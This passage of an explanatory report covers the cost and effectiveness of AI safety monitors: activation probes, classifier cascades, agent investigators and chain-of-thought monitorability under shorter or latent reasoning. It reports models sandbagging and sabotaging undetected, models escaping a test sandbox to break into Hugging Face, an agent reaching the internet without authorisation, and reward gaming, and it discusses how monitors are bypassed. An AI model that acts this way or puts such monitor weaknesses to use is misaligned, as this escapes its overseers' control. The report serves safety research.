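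| Probe, then the full guard for 5.5% | 0.44 billion | 0.8% |
| Probe alone | 0.0004 billion | 0.0007% |

Energy use doesn't follow these percentages exactly. A guard that reads a finished reply can process all its tokens together, so the chip fetches the guard's weights only once, and reading takes less energy per token than writing. But a guard meant to stop a harmful reply halfway has to read it in small batches while the main model is still writing, and the chip fetches the weights again for each batch. Larger batches save energy, but the user sees more of the reply before the guard can stop it.

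### How a probe works

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, which is the model's internal activity. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the text is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b) \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here a_t is the activity at token t, and the developer finds the weights w and the constant b by training on labelled examples. Suppose a_t had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2 and a constant of −3. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 3 = −1.5, which gives a probability of 18%.

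For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues assume 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. The probe multiplies and adds these 188,416 numbers, which takes about 377,000 operations per token. A guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 21,000 times as many operations per token.

The hard part is training the probe to react at the right moment. The labels say only whether a whole exchange is harmful, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two conversations that begin with the same harmless chemistry question, after which one turns dangerous. If every token counted equally in training, the shared opening would carry both labels, and the probe would learn to score it at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's contribution to the loss by

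$$\frac{\exp(\bar z_t / \tau)}{\sum_s \exp(\bar z_s / \tau)}$$

where z̄ is the probe's total before conversion to a probability, averaged over the last few tokens, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. With τ = 1, a token scoring −3 and one scoring +2 get weights of 0.7% and 99.3%. The harmless opening then has almost no influence, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a heavy penalty.

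The averaging prevents a single odd token from setting off an alarm. If one token scores +8 and the other 15 in the window score −2 each, the average is about −1.4, which still counts as harmless. In deployment, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the server then has to store only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. About 1.4% of the attempts got past the best probe. It did better than the smaller of two guard models and almost as well as the larger one, trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse when it read fewer layers or when either the weighting or the averaging was left out. The probe also raised more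 alarms on harmless scientific questions, which matters a great deal to chemists and biologists even if it barely changes the average.

Combining the probe with the Haiku guard worked better than combining two guards. The two guards tended to make the same mistakes, whereas the probe's mistakes were more independent. In the system that Anthropic prepared for production, the final score for a suspicious exchange is

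$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{guard}}$$

If the probe's score is 2 and the guard's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a strongly negative guard score can cancel a false alarm from the probe. The researchers tuned such weights on their test data, which may slightly overstate the combination's performance, though equal weights did nearly as well.

On the recorded attempts, this kind of cascade outperformed the Haiku guard alone with about a hundredth of the compute. The saving was smaller on real traffic because the probe sent 5.5% of it to the guard, which therefore used about an eighteenth of the compute it would have used alone.

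### Anthropic's figures and their baselines

Anthropic's first published system used two guard models, one for requests and one for replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe training the guards on artificial examples. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics (the "constitution") and had a language model generate requests and replies for each. They also translated and rephrased the examples. The guard for replies updated its score at every token, so the system could stop a reply midway.

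In automated tests, the guards raised the share of attempts to get around the main model's safety training that were refused from 14% to more than 95%. They added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model and increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues thought this was practical for deployment, but a year later Cunningham and colleagues, an overlapping group at the same company, were less satisfied.

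The newer work compares four systems. In this table, a "serious flaw" is a method that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute (older pair = 100) | Serious flaws per million test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of guards | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One larger guard that reads request and reply together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
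| Cascade of two guards | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The compute column is relative to the older pair of guards, not to the model they protect. Anthropic's claimed 40-fold reduction is from 150, the highest figure in the table, to 3.5. Compared with the older pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the older pair's overhead was close to the 23.7% from 2025, the newest system adds about 0.8% to the compute needed to run the main model. This estimate is rough because the main model changed between tests, and a monitor of fixed size has a smaller overhead on a larger model.

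For a chatbot answer that uses 0.34 Wh, a 23.7% overhead adds 0.08 Wh and a 0.8% overhead adds less than 0.003 Wh. Over a billion answers a day, the difference is about 78 megawatt-hours daily.

The cascade formula fits these figures well. If 27.8 is 0.43 of the compute needed to run the newer guard on all traffic, that guard alone would use about 64. Running it on 5.5% of traffic would then use 3.5, which matches the last row. Cunningham and colleagues also say that replacing the larger guard with the newer one cuts compute by a factor of three, which would put the newer guard at 50. They don't explain the difference between 50 and 64. At 50, the probe-first system would use only 2.8.

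The flaw rates are less certain than their decimal places suggest, because testers found few flaws. They found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 queries to the older pair, 2 in 226,000 for the larger guard, 5 in 569,000 for the cascade and 1 in 198,000 for the newest system. The three newer systems together had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the older pair's rate, which is good reason to think that the redesign helped. But if the newest system had been exactly as vulnerable as the cascade, testers would still have found one flaw or none about half the time, so there is little reason to think that adding the probe made the system safer as well as reducing compute.

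The four systems also protected three different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the testers' rewards between tests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the reward programme did find such methods for the two-guard cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. A rate per query is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who needs only one method and can share it.

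Monitors also refuse some requests, and how much the refusal rate has improved depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But in their table the older pair refuses only 0.073%, and both the larger guard and the cascade refuse less than the newest system. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the monitors scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the answers.

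A refusal rate of 0.05% would still mean 500,000 refusals a day for a service with a billion daily messages. If one message in 100,000 were dangerous, only 10,000 a day would be, so at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. An operator therefore can't simply use the saved energy to make the alarm more sensitive. It would be better used on a more accurate second stage with fewer false alarms.

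According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Google DeepMind uses a similar cascade, but its probe reads only one middle layer and checks only the user's input. The probe looks for requests for help with cyberattacks, which are harder to separate from legitimate work. Known methods of bypassing the safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every monitor Google tested. Neither company's system addresses a model that learns during reinforcement learning to keep its internal activity from triggering the probe.

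### Probes with more terms

A linear probe can miss a danger that shows only in a combination of signals. For instance, activity related to a chemical and activity related to secrecy might each be harmless alone. The extra terms in the classifier built by Oldfield and colleagues can pick up such combinations. After some simplification, the classifier is

$$s = b + w \cdot a + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_{kr}\,(u_{kr} \cdot a)^k$$

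where a is the average internal activity over the whole prompt. The part before the sums is an ordinary linear probe. Each u is a list of weights that picks out one pattern in the activity, and raising the result to the power k accounts for combinations of k numbers. The developer trains one value of k at a time and leaves the earlier terms unchanged, so stopping early still gives a working classifier.

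For 4,096 internal numbers, a full table of weights would have almost 17 million entries for pairs and about 69 billion for triples. The simplification, with R = 64 patterns, needs only about 262,000 weights for each added power.

With a threshold of 0.1, the classifier stops if the probability of harm is below 10% or above 90%, and otherwise adds the next term. Oldfield and colleagues tested this on four language models with up to 30 billion parameters, using the roughly 88,000 labelled examples in WildGuardMix. For certain models and categories of harmful prompt, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe. With early stopping, the classifier did about as well as when it computed every term, and it used only slightly more weights on average than a linear probe.

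The gain in accuracy is probably worth more than the saving from early stopping. At R = 64, each extra power takes about half a million operations, and the classifier computes it only once per prompt because its input is an average. By comparison, a guard with 4 billion parameters performs 8 billion operations for a single token. An operator could therefore compute all the terms every time with little extra energy. Early stopping would matter more if the next stage were another language model.

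The averaging also means that this method gives only one verdict on a whole prompt, and that a short dangerous passage in a long document may have little effect on the average. Unlike Anthropic's probe, it doesn't follow a reply token by token.

### When a probe is no longer cheap

A probe adds almost no computation while the main model is running, because the activations it reads are already on the chip. But if the operator has only the text, a language model has to process that text again to produce the activations. With a 27-billion-parameter model, this takes about 54 billion operations per token, compared with 377,000 for the probe itself. With a 4-billion-parameter model it takes 8 billion, so the probe saves no computation over using that smaller model as a guard.

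People monitoring a model often have its text but not its internal activity. A business that uses a closed model over the internet receives only text, and an outside auditor may have only the records. Even the developer may have to run last month's conversations through the model again to apply a new probe, because storing the activity takes so much space. At two bytes per number, the 188,416 numbers for one token take up about 377 kilobytes, so an agent's typical prompt of 68,000 tokens would need about 26 gigabytes.

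Using another model to read the text also changes what the probe measures. If the main model pursued a goal that never appeared in its text, its activations might contain a trace of that goal, but another model that read only the finished text could not reproduce it. The probe would then work much like an ordinary text classifier.

The developer has to fit a new probe for each main model and should check the probe again after quantizing the model, since rounding changes the activity the probe reads. Probes need relatively little training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on only about a quarter of the examples they had prepared for their guards, and found no benefit from using more.

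Besides probes, researchers at Anthropic use tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable text, and the company bases some of its production monitors on such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that the tools were not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence. That fits how companies have deployed probes so far, as a low-compute first check to select cases for a more compute-intensive one.

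### Why monitoring agents costs more

In August 2026, OpenAI described a cascade for monitoring agents. Its first classifiers run on every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol models uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its Astra models, which may have critical cyberattack abilities, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools.

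The overhead is roughly 20% of the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, not of its total compute or the compute used for training. If monitored inference were a tenth of everything OpenAI ran, the overhead across the company would be 2%. OpenAI has not said what share of its compute is monitored inference, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that customers won't pay for it. OpenAI also notes that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

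The classifiers at the start are probably a small part of the 20%. If they are anything like Anthropic's probe, they add far less than 1%, so most of the cost must come from the investigators. Let p be the share of work that reaches an investigator, and k the investigator's compute as a multiple of what the agent used on the same work. The overhead is then about

$$p \times k$$

An overhead of 20% could mean that investigators examine a fifth of all the work and use as much compute on it as the agents did. It could also mean that they examine 2% and use ten times as much. OpenAI has published neither the share of work examined nor the compute used per investigation. Reducing the overhead would call for a better first stage in the first case and less compute per investigation in the second.

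Both p and k are likely to be higher for agents than for chatbot requests. A request for weapons information usually contains signs of its subject, but the same command from an agent can be harmless or serious depending on what the agent had permission to do. Deleting a folder, for example, might be the assigned task, or it might destroy evidence. To tell which, the investigator has to read the instructions and the earlier steps, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

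A small investigator may not understand what a stronger agent is doing. If the agent exploits a new kind of flaw, the investigator has to recognise it as a flaw. Using a more capable model as the investigator raises k. An investigator that runs its own checks, for example by opening the files that an agent changed, is itself an agent and also uses a lot of compute to reread its context.

By October, OpenAI had divided the system into four layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation, followed by a human response (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). The company tests the layers on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its internal traffic, and has people try to get past the monitors.

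Anthropic's monitors can stop a reply between tokens, while OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system noticing something. If the alert is urgent, staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the work. A slower check can wait for more context and run when chips are free, which saves money. But an agent can copy a lot of data in half an hour, so slower checks only work if sandboxes and access limits contain the damage in the meantime.

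A 20% overhead on a coding task that uses 150 Wh is 30 Wh. That is almost as much energy as 90 short chatbot answers use, and about 10,000 times the estimated 0.003 Wh for Anthropic's check of one chatbot answer. An agent's task involves far more text than a single reply, and an agent can do much more harm, so the comparison isn't a criticism of OpenAI's engineering.

Investigators could use less compute by reusing stored results for text the agent has already processed, but only if they use the same model as the agent. That could create a weakness, because a copy of the agent might share its blind spots or help hide its misbehavior. Operators could also restrict what an agent can do, for example to reading public web pages, so that fewer of its actions need investigation.

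### How to tell whether cheap monitoring is good enough

An operator of a cascade sees only the harmful cases that its first stage passes on. The simplest check on the rest is to send a random sample of unflagged traffic to the most thorough monitor available. If that monitor finds nothing in n samples, the operator can be 95% confident that the share of harmful cases it would recognise is below about

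$$\frac{3}{n}$$

A 0.1% sample of a billion messages a day is a million messages. If running a thorough monitor on every message would add 15% overhead, running it on the sample would add only 0.015%. If it found no misses in the sample, the overall miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per million, or 3,000 messages a day. The check also couldn't reveal anything that the thorough monitor itself misses.

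Planted tests can fill some of that gap. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors, including that they cover all internal uses of the developer's models, would detect an agent running outside the developer's control, and deserve trust. Coverage comes first because a monitor that covers only half of the agents, and catches 99% of their incidents, catches less than half of all incidents if they are spread evenly.

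Evaluators could have agents carry out harmless imitations of theft or sabotage during ordinary tasks, without telling the people who run the monitors. If the monitors caught all 300 imitations in a test, the miss rate for that kind of incident would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. At 150 Wh per task, the agents would use 45 kilowatt-hours, little enough that evaluators could repeat the test for every new model. The evaluators should be free to change their methods after each failed attempt, because an attacker would do the same. They should also record how long each alert took and how much the agent could have done by then.

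The most useful measurement would be the change in monitoring overhead over time at a fixed standard of detection. For each new model, the developer would adjust its monitors until they again caught, say, 99% of planted incidents with no more false alarms than before, then publish the compute this took as a share of the compute used for the monitored inference. If that share stayed level or fell over several model generations, monitoring would remain effective at a manageable overhead. If it rose from 20% to 40% and then 80%, or if no amount of extra compute restored the 99% detection rate, developers would have to rely more on limiting what their agents can do.

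## Whether shorter reasoning is harder to monitor

Developers can often cut a model's reasoning by half or more and still let a monitor see that something in the prompt influenced the answer. Cutting it much further hides some influences, and shortened reasoning is usually a worse guide to how the model will answer similar questions. Most of the evidence comes from small models answering single questions, so it may not apply to frontier models or long agent tasks.

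Each reasoning token requires another pass through the model, which uses about 1 joule. Cutting 5,000 tokens of reasoning by 70% therefore saves about 1 Wh, almost three times the energy of a short chatbot answer. The cut also leaves a monitor with less text to read, and perhaps less evidence.

### OpenAI's measure of monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three kinds:

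- **Intervention:** the testers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- **Process:** a problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- **Outcome property:** the testers can check a fact about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

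OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean². For an intervention, let p₁ be the share of runs in which the model gives the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. At least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the hinted answers must then be due to the hint. If the monitor flags a share q of the hinted answers, its score is

$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \min\left(1,\ \frac{q}{(p_1 - p_0)/p_1}\right) \times \sqrt{s_0 \, s_1}$$

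where s₀ is the share of runs without the hint that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and s₁ is the same share for runs in which the hint was present but the model gave another answer. Suppose a hint raises the share of hinted answers from 20% to 50%. At least 60% of those answers are due to the hint. If the monitor flags 48% of them, the first factor is 0.8. With s₀ at 95% and s₁ at 90%, the score is 0.74. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing.

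Monitors generally scored higher when models reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Extra computation helped a monitor more when it could read the chain of thought, so hiding the reasoning could make monitoring less energy-efficient. One test of sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answer to please the user, was an exception with very low scores.

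Chance can distort measurements of monitorability. In one evaluation, monitorability seemed to fall late in reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding good results. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the fall to cases where the hint had no real effect but appeared to have one by chance. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a case counts and the rest to score it. After this correction, too few valid cases remained to report a decline.

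### The monitorability tax

OpenAI also trained a family of models that differed by a factor of 100 in pretraining compute, and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one at low reasoning effort, and was easier to monitor. A likely explanation is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can complete more steps without writing them down.

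The small model usually needs more computation in total, and OpenAI calls this extra cost a monitorability tax. With N for active parameters and T for tokens, it is roughly

$$\text{tax} = \frac{N_{\text{small}} \times T_{\text{small}}}{N_{\text{large}} \times T_{\text{large}}} - 1$$

In a hypothetical example, a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 1,000 tokens and performs about 200 trillion operations. If a model with 25 billion active parameters needs 6,000 tokens to do equally well, it performs about 300 trillion operations, a tax of 50%. If it needed only 4,000 tokens, there would be no tax. The tax in energy also depends on the server's load and on the key-value cache, which grows as the model writes more tokens.

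An operator willing to use the extra computation could instead let the large model reason for longer. OpenAI found that the small model was slightly less capable than the large model in that case but much easier to monitor, and it calls this loss of capability a monitorability tax too. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects as the reinforcement learning, so the tax might be larger on unfamiliar work.

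An option that uses less compute is to keep the reasoning short and ask the model about it afterwards, such as whether it did anything suspicious. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, these follow-up questions improved monitorability most at low reasoning effort. The monitor has to read the reasoning behind the follow-up answer, because the answer alone helped less. If an operator asked follow-up questions on 2% of the model's answers, and each follow-up response were half as long as the original, the model would generate 1% more tokens.

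### Training models to reason in fewer tokens

Selecting a lower reasoning effort, as an operator can, doesn't change the model's weights. A developer can also train a model to be brief, which might change what it writes down. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested three ways of training for brevity on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let n be the length of the response in tokens.

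ThinkPrune cuts off each response at L tokens before grading it, so the reward is c for the text within the limit. Shortening a response already below the limit does not increase its reward.

L1 puts a target length b in the prompt and penalises any difference from it:

$$r = c - \alpha\,|b - n|$$

The third method, a group length penalty, compares several responses to the same problem:

$$r = c + \beta \ell, \qquad \lambda = 0.5 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

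Here ℓ is λ for a correct response, and the smaller of λ and 0 for a wrong one. If three correct responses have 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens, λ is 0.5, 0 and −0.5 respectively. A wrong response with 400 tokens gets no bonus, so the model can't earn a reward just by stopping early. Unlike ThinkPrune, this method keeps rewarding shorter responses no matter how short they already are.

The researchers trained the models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. They measured faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning reflects the way the model actually decides. Nobody can observe that directly, so they gave other language models a question and the tested model's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. If a₀ is their accuracy without the reasoning and a₁ their accuracy with it, then

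$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

For the original Olmo model, the reasoning raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38.4% of the possible improvement. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training setting. These are five of the 15, with consistency measured as the share of repeated answers that match the model's most common one:

| Model and method | Reasoning shortened by | Faithfulness before and after | Consistency before and after |
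|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8%, 29.6% | 90.9%, 91.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, group penalty | 65% | 29.8%, 33.1% | 90.9%, 90.9% |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | 29% | 38.4%, 38.5% | 91.9%, 91.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, group penalty | 75% | 32.7%, 23.0% | 89.1%, 84.9% |
| Olmo3-7B, L1 with a 1,000-token target | about 70% | 38.4%, 21.3% | 91.9%, 84.4% |

Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimate that less consistent answers account for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 cases. If a model answers "yes" to the same question 60% of the time and "no" otherwise, no explanation can help anyone predict its answer with more than 60% accuracy. The original Olmo model, for example, predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level and named glucose as the reason. After L1 training, it still named glucose as the main risk factor but no longer followed that explanation reliably, predicting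 diabetes for about half of the patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal ones.

Developers could not make such a model predictable by restoring the deleted sentences, so this problem differs from missing text. The second row of the table shows that a much shorter chain can be slightly more faithful than the original.

### What a monitor still sees

Monitorability fell less than faithfulness did. Guan and colleagues explain that a monitor can work with incomplete reasoning. If a model omits "2 × 2 = 4" from a long multiplication, a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation.

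Lewis-Lim and colleagues first tested sycophancy by giving the models information about a user's opinions, either in a short profile or in raw material such as emails. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version on g-mean², although reasoning was up to 70% shorter. In their shorter reasoning, the models still began by summarising the user's views and relating them to the answer.

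The second test used 150 medical questions that each included a misleading sentence, such as one saying that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models. With L1's smallest target, 512 tokens, they fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, and Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some models' reasoning stopped mentioning the misleading sentence. Other models' reasoning cited it only as agreeing with a conclusion supposedly reached on medical grounds, so the monitor had no reason to treat it as the cause of the answer.

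The loss depended more on how far training had compressed a model's reasoning than on the reasoning's final length. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but Olmo scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Requiring a fixed minimum number of tokens would therefore be a poor safety rule.

Monitorability also does not measure how often an influence changes a model's answers. With the 512-token target, the misleading sentences changed Qwen3-4B's answers on about 28% of questions, up from 21%. If missed influences caused the whole shortfall in its monitorability score, their number would rise from about 3 to 11 per 100 questions. Developers should track that number too, because it can rise even if the monitor is as good as before.

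### Why the studies disagree

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann's team confirmed this in toy tasks by penalising reasoning above a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalising word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although their models learned to game the reward by reasoning in Chinese.

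The results may differ partly because of which tasks the length penalty applied to. Lewis-Lim and colleagues rewarded brevity on mathematics problems that contained no misleading hints, so training never directly rewarded a model for failing to mention one. If a developer penalises length on the same tasks that the monitor checks, training rewards the model for deleting the revealing sentence whenever the model can do without it. The medical results show that the amount of compression matters too.

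The disagreement with OpenAI's study is smaller than it looks. OpenAI mostly compared levels of reasoning effort, and some of its tests require the monitor to work out which method the model used. Reasoning that shows the method can take many more tokens than stating that a hint influenced the answer.

Developers may also be able to restore monitorability after compressing a model's reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about that output. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model can't learn to fool a particular one. It made reasoning easier to monitor in a model where compression had made it harder. The extra stage uses energy only once and could let the developer keep much of the energy saved on each request.

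### Reasoning without text

In ordinary reasoning, a model turns its internal state into a token and then reads that token back. A continuous-thought model skips the token and uses its internal state, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, directly as the next input:

$$\text{question} \to z_1 \to z_2 \to \dots \to z_K \to \text{answer}$$

*Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that the lack of words causes both the efficiency gain and the safety concern. Each latent step still takes a pass through the model, so the energy saving comes from using fewer steps. Existing methods typically use about ten, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026). At 1 joule per pass, replacing 1,000 written tokens with ten latent steps would cut the energy used for reasoning from 0.28 to 0.003 Wh.

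Reasoning with continuous thoughts is still somewhat less accurate than written reasoning. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The model solved 62% of the problems with written reasoning, about 56% with continuous thoughts and 26% with no reasoning.

They then trained the models to rely on hints and tested whether monitors could tell when a hint had changed an answer. In mathematics, the written reasoning often revealed the hint's influence. When the hint had changed the answer, the answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Such mismatches were much rarer in common-sense questions, because a model can write a plausible argument for almost any option, and the written text gave the monitor no advantage there.

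A probe of the model's internal activity was usually the best monitor, with or without written reasoning, but it transferred poorly to new common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues scored monitors by how often they ranked an influenced answer above an uninfluenced one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the new questions, the probe's score fell from 0.81 to 0.76 for written reasoning, from 0.91 to 0.74 for one kind of continuous thought, and from 0.78 to 0.53 for the other.

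Unlike a probe, an ordinary language model can check written reasoning without first training on labelled examples. One scored 0.87 this way on a new set of mathematics problems. This ability is probably the most important thing an operator loses by removing the text, because a reader can notice kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to train a probe for.

Looped models are a less drastic change. They still write their reasoning, but send each token through the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B, for example, has 48 layers and runs them four times, which gives it an effective depth of 192. Looping saves memory because each pass reuses the same weights, but four passes take about four times the arithmetic of one. Four passes therefore save arithmetic over a single pass only if the model writes less than a quarter as many tokens.

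Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, increased the loops in a 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model from four to eight. When they told the model to hide its use of a suggested answer, monitorability fell from 78% to 42% on logic questions and from 41% to 24% on science questions. Monitorability changed little on five of their eight tasks. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, though the models compared were trained on different data.

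### GPT-6 Astra

The closest case among models in wide use is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra is a looped model, while Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treated the looped architecture as a rumour. Whether or not it is looped, Astra writes a chain of thought, which OpenAI monitors. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that Astra reasons entirely without text.

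Astra's reasoning is nevertheless harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned overall, and found no sign of secret messages in its text.

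Shorter reasoning can't explain the whole decline. Astra's monitorability was lower than Sol's at most output lengths, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) points to better base models and some changes in architecture, which let models do more without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. A developer could therefore save tokens and lose monitorability by training a better model, even without penalising length.

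Competition could speed this up. Fortune reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Both had signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", according to the news site TNW (2026).

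### An experiment at frontier scale

Lewis-Lim and colleagues could not test long agent tasks, because even models with 32 billion parameters failed at them too often. A frontier developer could run this test by training versions of one model to reason 30%, 60% and 90% less, penalising length on agent tasks in one series and only on mathematics in another. A control version would get the same amount of training with no length penalty. The developer should also include a smaller model that reasons for longer, to measure the monitorability tax in watt-hours.

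Each version would work on long tasks with a planted influence, such as a note in a file that favours one supplier or a hidden instruction to copy data. Running the same tasks without the influence would show how often it changed the agent's actions. The monitors should include one that reads only the reasoning, one that sees only the actions and one that can ask follow-up questions. The developer would compare versions that do equally well on the ordinary work, and count both the influences missed per 1,000 tasks and the share each monitor catches.

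If a monitor catches about 90% of influences, measuring a change to within 3 percentage points takes about 770 influenced tasks per version. If the influence works 30% of the time, each version needs about 2,600 tasks with the influence and as many without it. At 150 Wh each, these roughly 5,200 tasks would use about 780 kWh. A service that halved the 4.7 Wh it uses for an answer with extended reasoning would save that much energy over about 330,000 answers.

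If the versions with 60% less reasoning stayed within 3 points of the control in both series, developers could get most of the energy saving and keep using the monitor. If only the penalty on agent tasks made monitoring worse, they could train for shorter reasoning on other material. If both series lost much more than 3 points, developers would have to choose between longer reasoning, a smaller model whose reasoning is easier to read, and monitors that don't depend on the text.

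## Whether cost pressure and the law change what developers do

Developers have left some uses of their models unmonitored, but little in the published cases suggests that a shortage of energy was the reason. Researchers at Anthropic named computation as an obstacle to one safeguard. In other cases, the developer had thought the activity less risky, had overlooked it, or had switched safeguards off to test what a model could do. OpenAI widened its monitoring within weeks of a serious incident, and the drawback was largely delays to its research. Laws in Europe and the United States require robustness, testing or energy records from some developers, but the ones discussed here don't rank these aims or exempt safety computation.

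### Why some uses went unmonitored

The clearest evidence that cost held back a safeguard comes from Anthropic. In January 2026 its researchers wrote that an overhead of about 23% had made their first monitors for weapons-related requests less practical to deploy. With an overhead of 23.7%, monitors use 19% (0.237 / 1.237) of the computing power that serves monitored requests. Anthropic states in the registration statement for its planned stock market listing, which Gan cites, that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. A chip running a monitor was therefore unavailable to a customer or a researcher. Electricity mattered much less, since it makes up about 7% of a data centre's cost. The monitors' refusals were also an obstacle to deployment.

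OpenAI had a wider gap in its monitoring. Until August 2026, it concentrated on monitoring models in use inside the company and its largest reinforcement learning runs, because it considered these the riskiest, and did not monitor all the other training and test runs in which models used tools. In July, models taking a test of hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was not running chain-of-thought monitors on that test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

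OpenAI does not give cost as the reason for the narrower coverage, though cost may have contributed. The company had left out other protections, including the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In a later test, restoring these protections reduced a model's tendency to attack the infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A server can process standing instructions once and reuse the result, so leaving them out would have saved little energy.

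Some of the failure had nothing to do with computing. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI now says it should have responded faster to some early signals, and it has written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

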